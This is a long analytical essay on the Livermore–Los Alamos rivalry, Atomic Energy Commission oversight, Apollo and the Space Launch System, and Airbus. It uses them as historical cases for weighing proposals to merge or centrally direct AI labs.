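For its first five years, the Commission had only one laboratory that designed nuclear explosives, Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked there during the war, wanted a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. After the Soviet test of August 1949, he argued that Los Alamos was doing too little and needed a competitor.

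According to *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), the leading opponents of a second weapons laboratory were Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired its scientific advisory committee. One worry was that the new laboratory would compete with Los Alamos for the few people who could do the work. Both men later testified that they changed their minds partly because a group of experienced young physicists from Berkeley was available to staff it.

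Teller failed to convince the Commission to create a new laboratory, so he took his case to the Defense Department and to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Air Force backed him in late 1951, and the Commission gave in within months. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, made the decision less expensive by offering a site he already had at Livermore, a former naval air station where he was building a giant accelerator to make plutonium. The accelerator never worked well and the Commission cancelled it, but the new laboratory took over the site. It opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a budget of $600,000.

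By then Teller's original argument had weakened. He and Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable principle for the hydrogen bomb in March 1951, and Los Alamos successfully tested one in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. The monopoly laboratory had delivered the weapon its critics said it was neglecting, though their pressure may have sped up the work.

Livermore's first two bombs, tested in Nevada in 1953, fizzled. According to the blog post *Koon* (2020), Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, asked, "Where are the new ideas?" Another Livermore design failed at Bikini in 1954. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) treats these failures as a sign that the newcomers were taking a fresh look at weapons design, but inexperience would have produced failures too. The failures did not slow the laboratory's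 growth. By 1954 it had well over a thousand staff, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Its designs began to work in 1955.

Livermore's breakthrough came from a customer, the Navy, which wanted a warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could build one with the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, at less than a tenth the size of any earlier weapon of that kind (Bartman 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). Los Alamos sent only token representatives to the study that followed, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. Livermore won the job in 1957, and the first submarine armed with these Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. By the end of the decade, Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the American strategic stockpile.

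### Whether the rivalry paid

Polaris is the best evidence that having two weapons laboratories helped, because the Navy could turn to the second when the first showed little interest. The National Academies count more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and credit them with smaller warheads and safer explosives. Each laboratory could also catch the other's mistakes. In the 1980s Livermore promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion as a missile defence, and Los Alamos showed that the concept would not work. A single laboratory might have found the problem itself, but it would have had less reason to look for it.

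Rivals can also be wrong about each other. Washington Monthly reports that Livermore reviewed Los Alamos's W88 warhead at the end of the Cold War and mistakenly judged it unsafe. The same article quotes Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies both laboratories, as saying that the best way to learn what is wrong with a big Livermore project is to ask people at Los Alamos. Such criticism from a rival may be the most useful result for an outside overseer.

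Most of the praise comes from people close to the laboratories. It is also unclear whether more weapons innovation was good. Sybil Francis, who wrote the MIT thesis *Warhead politics* on the two-laboratory system, argues in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) that the rivalry drove innovation in the arms race as much as the Soviet Union did. If so, the competition produced better warheads but may have made the world more dangerous.

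How the rivalry worked matters more to anyone planning a merger than the verdict on it. The Commission owned both laboratories and the University of California managed both, so a single owner can preserve competition inside a merged programme. But the Commission did not want to, and gave way only because the Air Force and members of Congress had the power to insist. According to Francis's thesis, an informal rule against duplicating work also shaped what the laboratories did. The laboratories kept separate staffs, and their military customers could award a job to either one.

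### How the overseers became patrons

The campaign for Livermore succeeded through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress had created in the 1946 Act to oversee the Commission. The Commission had to keep the committee's nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", and every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to them. This was far more scrutiny than Congress had given the Manhattan Project. But because of secrecy, other members of Congress could not easily question the committee's advice, and the committee soon wanted a bigger programme than the Commission did. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, describes a "military-Congressional alliance" in the fight over the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

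Oppenheimer and his advisory committee had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them in January 1950. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The 1946 Act required the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who needed restricted data, so the Commission could reopen the question of his clearance. The Commission's charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

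A security panel heard the case against Oppenheimer from 12 April to 6 May 1954. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) tells the story at length. The panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners agreed by four to one. There were grounds for concern, since he had had many Communist friends and admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war. But the Army had known most of this when it kept him in charge of Los Alamos. He had already left the advisory committee in 1952, and his consulting contract had only a day left to run when the commissioners voted. In practice, the decision mostly affected other scientists, who now knew that unwelcome advice could be listed among the charges against them. In 2022 the Energy Department voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

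In August 1954 Congress gave the Commission a second conflict of interest. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* now let private companies build and own reactors if the Commission licensed them, though the government still owned all the nuclear fuel. The Commission therefore had to get an industry started, supply its fuel and judge whether its reactors were safe.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of electricity companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it would be safe there, but the Commission issued a construction permit and kept the report from the public. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, was furious. The next year he helped pass the Price-Anderson Act, which made such reports public. The Act also capped what the nuclear industry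 would have to pay after an accident, because companies would not build reactors without a cap. Anderson was thus both overseeing the industry and supporting it. The Detroit reactor opened, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Much of the research on radiation hazards also depended on the Commission's money. In 1963 Livermore set up a biomedical division to study the effects of fallout, partly because its Plowshare programme proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals. The division's first director, John Gofman, later disagreed publicly with the Commission about the danger, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). Livermore kept growing even during the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, when it added a thousand employees and its budget rose from $55 million to $78 million.

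The government had created the atomic industry, so this was not the usual kind of capture, in which an industry takes over its regulator. Safety regulation, scientific advice and congressional oversight became less independent, and the beneficiaries were mostly public bodies: the Commission's development side, its laboratories, the armed forces and the Joint Committee. After 1954, the reactor companies benefited too. Congress made this possible by putting promotion and safety in one agency and sending all atomic legislation to one committee. The secrecy rules then kept much of the evidence from outsiders, and the clearance system let the Commission shut out a critic who already knew the secrets.

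Congress had told the Commission to promote atomic energy, so its officials were arguably obeying the law. They could also refuse money to powerful people, and they cancelled Lawrence's accelerator. In 1964 the Defense Department cancelled Livermore's nuclear-powered missile engine a week after a successful test because it had no use for it. As the customer for military programmes, the department could reject them. People living near a planned reactor had no comparable power, and they had to rely for protection on an agency that also wanted the reactor built.

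Criticism of the Atomic Energy Commission's safety rules grew through the 1960s, and in 1974 Congress voted to break up the Commission. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled licensing and safety, while a separate agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons laboratories. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

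## Apollo, 1958 to 1972, and the programmes it left behind

Apollo was the American programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) ran it. NASA began work in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Congress chose a civilian agency over the armed forces, as it had for atomic energy. But NASA did most of its work in public, and it bought its rockets and spacecraft from private companies that remained rivals.

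### Assembling NASA

When NASA opened, it took over the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government research body with about 8,000 staff and laboratories in Virginia, Ohio and California. Two months later the Army handed over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran under contract. The Army fought harder to keep Wernher von Braun's rocket team, which was based in Alabama. Von Braun had designed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany, and no other American group had as much experience with large rockets. The Army gave way in 1959, after the Defense Department decided that the giant Saturn rocket the team was designing had no military use. More than 4,000 people moved to NASA in 1960.

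This was a real merger, though only of organisations that were already publicly funded. The centres kept their sites and staff. After President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961 of landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended, they argued for a year about how to do it. Von Braun's engineers wanted to use several launches and join the payloads in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, at the old NACA laboratory in Virginia, wanted to send a small lander down from a ship orbiting the Moon, which would need only one large rocket. When his superiors dismissed the idea, he bypassed them and wrote to NASA headquarters. Von Braun endorsed Houbolt's plan in June 1962, and NASA adopted it. The merged agency still had engineers with different views, and its leaders could make a decision that bound all of them.

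NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, disliked adding people to the government payroll and thought that contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry, so NASA expanded mainly through contractors. According to *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley's (2023) study of the space race's effect on the economy, NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300 between 1960 and 1965, while its contractors' workforce on NASA projects grew from 30,500 to 376,700. Ten firms received nearly 70% of the contract money in 1965. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas Aircraft each built one stage of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket. North American also built the command module, which carried the crew, and Grumman built the lander.

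These firms competed mainly before NASA awarded the contracts. Five teams bid for the command module in 1961, and NASA chose North American even though its evaluators had ranked the Martin Company first. From then on NASA depended on one supplier for each major part, usually under a cost-plus contract, because nobody could estimate in advance what such new machines would cost. The Manhattan Project had built rival plants in case one failed, whereas NASA relied more on testing and on a large in-house staff who could tell when a contractor's work was poor.

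NASA headquarters also overruled its centres on how to test rockets. Von Braun's team preferred to fly a new rocket one stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, who had just taken charge of human spaceflight, ordered the team to test the whole Saturn V at once, and its first flight succeeded in November 1967. NASA did not need to own contractors such as Boeing and Douglas, or merge them, for Mueller to give that order. Anyone who wants an Apollo programme for AI could likewise call for central direction without asking the labs to merge.

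### What Apollo cost

Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, reconstructed the cost of Apollo from NASA's old budget documents. His figures, in the society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, are much higher than those of the Congressional Research Service.

| Estimate | Dollars of the day | Adjusted for inflation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
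| Congressional Research Service | $19.4 billion | $98 billion in 2008 dollars | NASA's own total for Apollo |
| The Planetary Society | $25.8 billion | $309 billion in 2025 dollars | Apollo with facilities, salaries and overheads |
| The Planetary Society, wider count | $28 billion | $338 billion in 2025 dollars | The same, with the Gemini flights and robotic Moon probes |

Overheads explain most of the gap between the figures before adjusting for inflation. The adjusted figures are further apart because Dreier uses NASA's price index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than general prices. Anyone who wants to make a new programme look modest beside Apollo can therefore defensibly cite the larger figure.

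Apollo's peak share of GDP matched the Manhattan Project's, but its peak share of federal spending, 2.2%, was about twice as high, because the Second World War had made the federal budget larger relative to GDP. NASA as a whole peaked at 4.4% of the federal budget, according to Kantor and Whalley. The workforce of 411,000 in 1965 was over three times the Manhattan Project's peak.

NASA's early estimate had been about $20 billion, so Apollo overran by less than a third, far less than the bomb programme did. This was partly because James Webb, Glennan's successor, had deliberately padded his engineers' figures. It also helped that spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society argues that early money let engineers solve hard problems before they delayed the rest of the programme. Few of NASA's later programmes have had budgets that peaked so early.

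### Computer chips and the wider economy

Apollo's best-known benefit to another industry came from its guidance computer, which used integrated circuits, or chips. A chip puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. American companies had invented chips only a few years earlier, and they were still expensive and unproven when the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory chose them for Apollo in 1962. The laboratory built the computer's logic from thousands of copies of a single simple circuit, so manufacturers could focus on making that one reliably. By a widely repeated estimate, the project took about 60% of the chips made in the United States in 1963.

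As producers gained experience making chips in quantity, the average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to between $2 and $3 in 1968. By then most chips went to private customers. NASA deserves only part of the credit, because the Air Force bought huge numbers for its Minuteman II missile and soon became the larger customer. Neither had invented the chip, but both paid high prices early, insisted on reliability, and left the producers free to sell to anyone else. These two big buyers helped create a market by being willing to overpay, whereas arguments about consolidation usually present a dominant buyer as holding prices down.

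It is hard to tell whether the rest of the economy gained in the same way, because NASA gave its money to firms and places that were already good at high technology and might have grown anyway. To get around this, Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for technical terms similar to those in declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. The reports showed what spaceflight required, regardless of what American firms happened to be good at. Kantor and Whalley counted an industry in a given county as capable if its pre-1958 patents resembled Soviet space technology more than the median did.

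They then tracked manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. In the two space industries, transport equipment and electronics, they measured how much more the capable places grew than the others after the space race began. They subtracted the same gap in industries that had little to do with space, which removes any general advantage of inventive places.

*Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that the industries that received the money grew by 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital. Other industries in the same county did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending raised output by only about 30 cents. Firms became bigger without becoming much more productive, and the effects were hardly larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Kantor attributes this to Apollo mostly combining existing ideas and speeding them up.

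The chips do not contradict this finding, because a cheaper chip helps computer makers in every county and a comparison between counties will largely miss that benefit. Kantor and Whalley also caution that their method leaves out benefits outside manufacturing, research in universities and NASA's own centres, and technology that spread abroad. Still, the finding weakens the argument for a new moonshot based on its side effects, and Whalley advises asking how much the mission itself is worth.

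### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed the countdown in a sealed command module on the launch pad. The first crewed Apollo flight was due less than four weeks later.

Webb appointed a review board under Floyd Thompson, who directed NASA's laboratory in Virginia. The board reported in April that it could not identify the spark but thought an electrical fault the most likely source. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, and it contained a lot of ordinary materials that burn fiercely in those conditions. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even in good conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out. Because the rocket contained no fuel, nobody had classed the test as hazardous, and no emergency team was standing by. The board also found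 poor design, workmanship and quality control, and wrote that the Apollo team had neglected mundane questions of crew safety while it worked on the difficulties of space travel.

NASA had several warnings before the Apollo 1 fire. In December 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, sent North American a scathing review of its delays, costs and workmanship. The company had earlier suggested a cabin atmosphere that included nitrogen, but NASA rejected it because pure oxygen was simpler and lighter. Oxygen fires had also broken out in several American test chambers. But NASA's previous spacecraft had flown safely on pure oxygen, and NASA both set the deadline and decided which risks to accept.

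NASA did not know that Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, had died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, because the Soviet government kept the accident secret until the 1980s. Rivals cannot learn from failures they hide from each other, which is a fair argument for merging, or at least for sharing accident reports. The argument is weaker here because NASA had not acted on the fires it did know about.

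After the fire, NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material, protected the wiring and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA and North American also replaced the managers responsible for the spacecraft. Congress held hearings and created an outside safety panel to advise NASA.

The next American crew did not fly until October 1968, about twenty months after the planned date. Every American astronaut had to wait, because the country had only one programme and one spacecraft. The landing was delayed less, since the lander was already running late and uncrewed tests continued. Some of Apollo's managers later said they would have missed Kennedy's deadline without the pause, which gave them time to repair a bad spacecraft.

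Jared Isaacman, NASA's current administrator, wants the agency to recover Apollo's pace, and points out that the first landing came only nine months after the programme's first crewed flight. In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he called it a delusion to think that more time, more money and fewer flights make spaceflight safer. The nine months are a poor example of this, because they followed twenty months in which NASA stopped flying crews and spent time and money making the spacecraft safer.

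### From Apollo to the Space Launch System

In its budget proposal in 1973, NASA said that Apollo had achieved its planned objectives and needed no more funds. The programme ended, but the organisations that had carried it out were harder to shut down. NASA closed one small electronics centre and kept its big ones. Kantor and Whalley cite figures showing that by 1988 contractors' employment on NASA work had fallen by more than 90% from its peak, while NASA's own staff had fallen by only about a third. The two counts may not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap between the two declines is large.

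Congress had cared from the start about which states got the money. NASA put the centre that controlled the Moon flights in Houston, home of the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw its budget. When members complained that a few states got most of the contracts, NASA replied that it chose suppliers for their competence. That answer was easier to give while the country was racing the Soviet Union and had a deadline to meet.

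In 1972 President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft, which gave the Apollo centres and several of the old contractors new work. A later programme, Constellation, was meant to return astronauts to the Moon using rockets based on Shuttle parts. President Obama cancelled it in 2010, and Congress responded by ordering a new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The law specified how much the rocket must lift and required NASA to use existing contracts, workers and Shuttle components wherever practicable. NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG) notes that Congress continued the rocket, capsule and launch facilities without clearly defined missions for them. They were given a mission seven years later under Artemis, the present programme to return to the Moon.

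Some of the SLS contracts are older than the rocket. NASA OIG (2024) lists a $4.4 billion booster contract with Northrop Grumman that began in April 2006 and an engine contract with Aerojet Rocketdyne that began two months later. Congress wanted the first launch by 2016 (SpaceRef), but the SLS first flew in November 2022.

NASA OIG estimated that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion. That covers building and operating the rocket, its Orion capsule and the ground systems, but not the billions already spent on development. Paul Martin, then the inspector general, told a House committee in 2022 that the costs were unsustainable. NASA planned to buy later rockets, without competition, from a joint venture of Boeing and Northrop Grumman, the main existing suppliers. NASA OIG projected that each would cost $2.5 billion without the capsule, a figure NASA hoped to halve.

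The strongest evidence of political capture is that two administrations, fifteen years apart, tried to end the work, and Congress kept much of it going both times. The second attempt came in May 2025, when the White House proposed retiring the SLS and Orion after three flights. *Boeing's moon rocket faces uncertain future under Trump's NASA* (Pashankar, 2026) reports that lobbyists from Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, then went to Congress. Artemis has suppliers in all 50 states, but the lobbyists concentrated on Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brian Babin of Texas, where many jobs depend on the programme. By July Cruz had led a push to restore about $6.7 billion.

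A more charitable explanation is that legislators may reasonably want to keep skills that would take years to rebuild. The SLS did carry four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, which no other available rocket could have done. Small budgets also slow a programme down. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) projects that Artemis will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo, in 2025 dollars. But a shortage of money cannot explain why the law favoured existing suppliers before anyone had decided what the rocket was for.

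Isaacman has been able to cut parts of the programme. In 2015 Congress told NASA to design a more powerful upper stage for the SLS. Boeing's contract for it had more than doubled, to almost $2 billion, by the time NASA stopped the work in March 2026, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* reports that the combined cost of the stage and three other Artemis projects that NASA cancelled or repurposed had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, with delivery dates up to seven years late. The replacement is an existing stage from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so some of the money will still go to the same companies.

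In his October speech Isaacman promised no more programmes that were "too big to fail" and no more compromises for "the lobby of suppliers". The SLS rocket has survived so far. It is due to launch the next crew in 2027, and NASA still plans to use a standard version for later missions while it looks for commercial alternatives. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* that on 23 November 2026 the White House asked Congress for an extra $2 billion for Artemis, some of it for SLS-related hardware. The administration wants a landing in 2028, before President Trump leaves office and before Chinese astronauts arrive, and that deadline makes it risky to give up the only rocket that works.

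### The fixed-price alternative

Meanwhile, NASA took a different approach to buying cargo ships for the International Space Station. From 2006 it offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed development milestones. The companies put in their own money, owned what they built and could sell it to others. NASA dropped one of the first two winners, Rocketplane Kistler, within about a year because it failed to raise enough private money, and hired another firm instead. The other original winner, SpaceX, developed its Falcon 9 rocket for roughly $300 million. NASA later used its cost model to estimate that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion on the same rocket, depending on how it managed the work.

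Boeing has worked for NASA under both fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the space station, worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX first flew a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner did so only in 2024, and had so much trouble that NASA brought it back without its crew. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the project, whereas the government paid for the overruns on its cost-plus work for the SLS rocket. NASA's astronauts kept flying because there was a second supplier, which Apollo did not have in 1967.

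Fixed prices do not ensure that work finishes on time. NASA has also used them for the new lunar landers, which SpaceX and Blue Origin are building separately. ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development* describes a March 2026 audit that found SpaceX's contract had grown by only 6% since 2021 but the schedules had slipped. NASA will wait for tests before deciding which lander to use in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

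The comparison with the SLS is also not quite fair, because Falcon 9 is a much smaller rocket and SpaceX could expect to sell it to satellite companies, while hardly anyone except a government wants to send people to the Moon. Few firms would accept a fixed price for something that nobody knows how to build and that has one customer, unless a very rich owner will cover the losses. NASA could not have bought Apollo at a fixed price in 1961. By 2010 large rockets were well understood and private companies were offering to build them, but the law steered NASA back to its existing suppliers.

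## Airbus and Europe's computer mergers, from the 1960s

Airbus, the European maker of airliners, began as an agreement between governments and became a single company only in 2001. Airbus and Boeing now build nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. Unlike the bomb programme and Apollo, Airbus had to win customers who could buy from someone else. From the 1960s, European governments also merged their computer makers to catch up with an American leader, but those mergers did much worse.

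### Weak firms and a strong rival

An airliner costs about as much to design whether the maker sells a hundred or a thousand. A development bill of $1 billion adds $10 million to the cost of each aircraft over a run of 100, but $2 million over a run of 500. Workers also get quicker with practice. American engineers noticed in the 1930s that each doubling of total output cut the labour per aircraft by roughly a fifth, so the 400th takes about 36% less labour than the 100th. A maker with few sales therefore has higher costs per aircraft, which makes it harder to sell more.

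Britain had flown the first jet airliner and France had built a good short-haul jet, but in the 1960s neither country sold enough aircraft to compete with the Americans on cost. European manufacturers together built 13% of large passenger aircraft, half the share of the American firm Douglas alone, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, an article from American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy. Governments feared that Boeing's new 747 would make the American lead permanent, and no private investor was willing to fund a rival.

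France, Britain and West Germany set up a working group on a wide-body (two-aisle) airliner in 1965. Two years later they agreed to pay the full cost of developing it, as Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* recounts. The British government dropped out in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a contractor to build the wings. The French and West German makers founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970, and Spain's CASA soon joined them. Britain came back in 1979, when the aircraft had begun to sell, and got a fifth of the consortium. It could bargain because its partners needed the wings, just as its uranium had let it bargain in the 1940s.

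### National shares and repayable loans

Airbus Industrie used a French legal form that lets firms run a joint business without merging. It marketed and sold the aircraft, while the partners built them in their own factories. From 1979 the French and German partners each held 37.9%, British Aerospace held 20% and Spain's CASA held 4.2%. Governments and firms negotiated who would build what, roughly in line with these shares. For the first model, the A300, France made the cockpit and control systems, Germany much of the fuselage, Britain the wings, the Netherlands the wings' moving parts and Spain the horizontal tail, according to American Compass (2023). Workers in Toulouse assembled the sections.

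This arrangement gave the partners a reason to overcharge, because each of them owned part of Airbus and also sold parts to it. A partner that raised its price by one dollar would gain the dollar as a supplier and lose only its share of that dollar as an owner. British Aerospace, with a 20% share, would have kept 80 cents of every extra dollar it charged for a wing. The partners could not easily catch each other overcharging, since each knew only its own costs.

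Airlines limited the damage governments could do, because they would not buy a bad or overpriced aircraft to please them. According to Works in Progress, the focus on customers was the biggest reason for Airbus's success. Airlines thought the first design was too large, so the engineers cut it from 300 seats to about 250. They also chose an American engine, although Rolls-Royce had expected to supply its own. Governments strongly influenced where the work was done, but they gave managers considerable freedom to decide what kind of aircraft to build.

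Governments paid for much of the development through launch aid, a loan that the maker repays with a royalty on each aircraft sold. For example, a maker that borrowed $900 million and paid a royalty of $3 million per aircraft would repay the loan after 300 sales, ignoring interest. If it sold only 150, taxpayers would lose half their money. Governments charged much less for that risk than a bank would have. American Compass puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018. Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, after twenty years, which is longer than most private investors would have waited.

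Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, so a weak dollar hurts a European maker. When the carmaker Daimler-Benz took over Airbus's German partner in 1989, it insisted that the German government also insure it against that risk. The economist Gernot Klepper expected the guarantee to cost about 240 million marks in 1990 alone.

By the late 1990s the partners wanted to develop a giant airliner, the A380, and were finding hidden costs and divided control harder to tolerate. Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas added to the pressure. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a new company, EADS. The next year EADS and the British partner, now BAE Systems, turned Airbus into an ordinary company, owned 80% by EADS and 20% by BAE. By then the partners had built several successful aircraft together.

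### Who gained from Airbus

Airbus combined weak national firms into a strong new competitor in the world market. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would remove a strong competitor, which is the main reason to be careful with calls for an "Airbus for AI". It is less clear who benefited from Airbus's entry, or by how much.

Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, used a computer model to compare the aircraft market with and without Airbus, adjusting the model to match what they knew about costs and sales. They concluded that Airbus was probably a modestly profitable investment for Europe, mostly because it took profits from the American makers, and that McDonnell Douglas suffered most. Airlines gained less than one might expect because, although more competition pushes prices down, dividing sales among more makers gives each a shorter production run and higher costs. These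 results depend on the makers' costs, which they kept secret and the economists had to estimate.

The loss to McDonnell Douglas makes it less clear that Airbus added a competitor. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Without Airbus, one of them might have survived as Boeing's rival, so Airbus may have partly replaced American competition. But Boeing might also have ended up with the market to itself if Airbus had never existed.

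Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, relied less on assumptions about costs. They collected worldwide data on the prices, sales and features of wide-body aircraft from 1969 to 1998, and assumed that each airline buys the aircraft it values most. In their model, the value of aircraft j to airline i is

u_ij = x_jβ − αp_j + ξ_j + τ_ij.

In this equation, x_j is features such as range and seating, p_j is the price, ξ_j is quality that the economists cannot observe, and τ_ij is the airline's own taste. The coefficient α measures how much a higher price puts buyers off. It is hard to estimate because makers charge more for better aircraft, which can sell well despite their price. Irwin and Pavcnik therefore used price differences with other causes, including wages, the price of aluminium and the features of rival aircraft. In the 2001 draft, this correction nearly doubled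 their estimate of α.

The same draft estimated that raising an aircraft's price by 1% reduced its market share by about 2.9% in the early 1970s and 7.8% in the late 1990s. For a firm that sells a single model, the most profitable margin, as a share of the price, is one divided by this number, so it would have fallen from about 34% to 13%. Actual makers sell several models and can charge somewhat more, since some of the customers who abandon one model buy another from the same maker. Competition had clearly become fiercer although two makers had left, but Irwin and Pavcnik attribute this to the growing number of models and used aircraft, so Airbus accounts for only part of the increase.

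They then looked at a 1992 agreement between the United States and the European Community that limited subsidies for airliners and capped launch aid at a third of the development cost. Aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% afterwards, which fits a 5% rise in the cost of making one more aircraft. Boeing's prices rose along with Airbus's, which suggests that European taxpayers had been making aircraft cheaper for airlines worldwide. The inference is fairly indirect, because other things also changed in the early 1990s.

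More competitors are not always better in the aircraft industry. Irwin and Pavcnik describe a simulation by the economist Lanier Benkard in which limiting any one firm's market share harmed consumers. Where long production runs matter this much, merging to gain scale can be justified even if it leaves fewer firms.

The United States ended the 1992 agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization about launch aid. The Europeans complained about American help for Boeing. Over the next fifteen years the organisation found that both sides had given illegal subsidies, and it allowed each to impose tariffs on the other. In 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend those tariffs for five years. A country that subsidises a national or regional champion may therefore lose trade in other industries.

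### The A380's wiring

The A380, the largest airliner ever built, was Airbus's worst failure. It was the first big project of EADS, which a French and a German chief executive ran together. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that France built the nose sections, Germany the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tails. Hamburg filled in part of the River Elbe to enlarge its factory. French taxpayers paid to widen roads and bridges so that lorries could carry the wings to Toulouse.

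Each A380 contained about 500 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed much of it, but when the sections reached Toulouse, workers found that the wiring did not fit. The German and Spanish offices were using version 4 of a design program called Catia, while the French and British offices used version 5, according to Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*. The engineers in Hamburg could not add their changes to the aircraft's shared digital model in France. The Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* reports that their version ran on an older operating system, which also made it hard to include changes from flight tests.

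Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, had seen the danger and asked engineers in all the countries to use a single design system, but he had not managed to make Hamburg switch. Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for about three months in 2006, blamed the company's incomplete integration. The sites had shared one owner since 2001 but kept their own tools and much of their independence. Politicians on both sides defended jobs in their own country, so closing a site or moving its work was always a diplomatic problem.

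The A380 came about two years late. The delays cost EADS roughly €5 billion in lost profits, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*, and several senior managers lost their jobs. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021, after building about 250, but the main reason was that airlines had come to prefer smaller twin-engine jets.

An Airbus executive told AIN's *Farnborough Air Show* (2006) that the digital model was also poor, so that brackets did not fit and walls appeared where the drawings showed open space. The model also ignored that aluminium wire shortens more than copper when it bends, and many wires were too short. A company with one site could have made these mistakes. Dividing complicated work is risky for any company. Boeing divided the work on its 787 among suppliers in several countries for commercial reasons, and that aircraft was more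 than three years late. Politics made matters worse at Airbus because managers could not freely change how the work was divided when the arrangement stopped working.

### Satellites and fighters in 2026

European governments and companies are still trying to repeat Airbus's success. In October 2025 Airbus, France's Thales and Italy's Leonardo announced that they would merge their space businesses under the code name Bromo. Airbus would own 35% of the new company and the other two 32.5% each, and it would have annual sales of about €6.5 billion, according to *EU-Kommission will "Project Bromo" durchwinken* (2026). The three companies hope to compete with SpaceX and its Starlink satellites.

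The European Commission, which has to approve large mergers, was at first divided. Euractiv's *Fusion des géants européens du spatial* reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, praised the plan in September 2026. The competition commissioner remained cautious, according to *Projet Bromo* (Duplaa, 2026). The Commission had blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019, but it has since been revising its rules so that European firms can grow larger. The companies had not formally applied by 19 October, though Bloomberg reported that the Commission would approve the merger quickly once they did.

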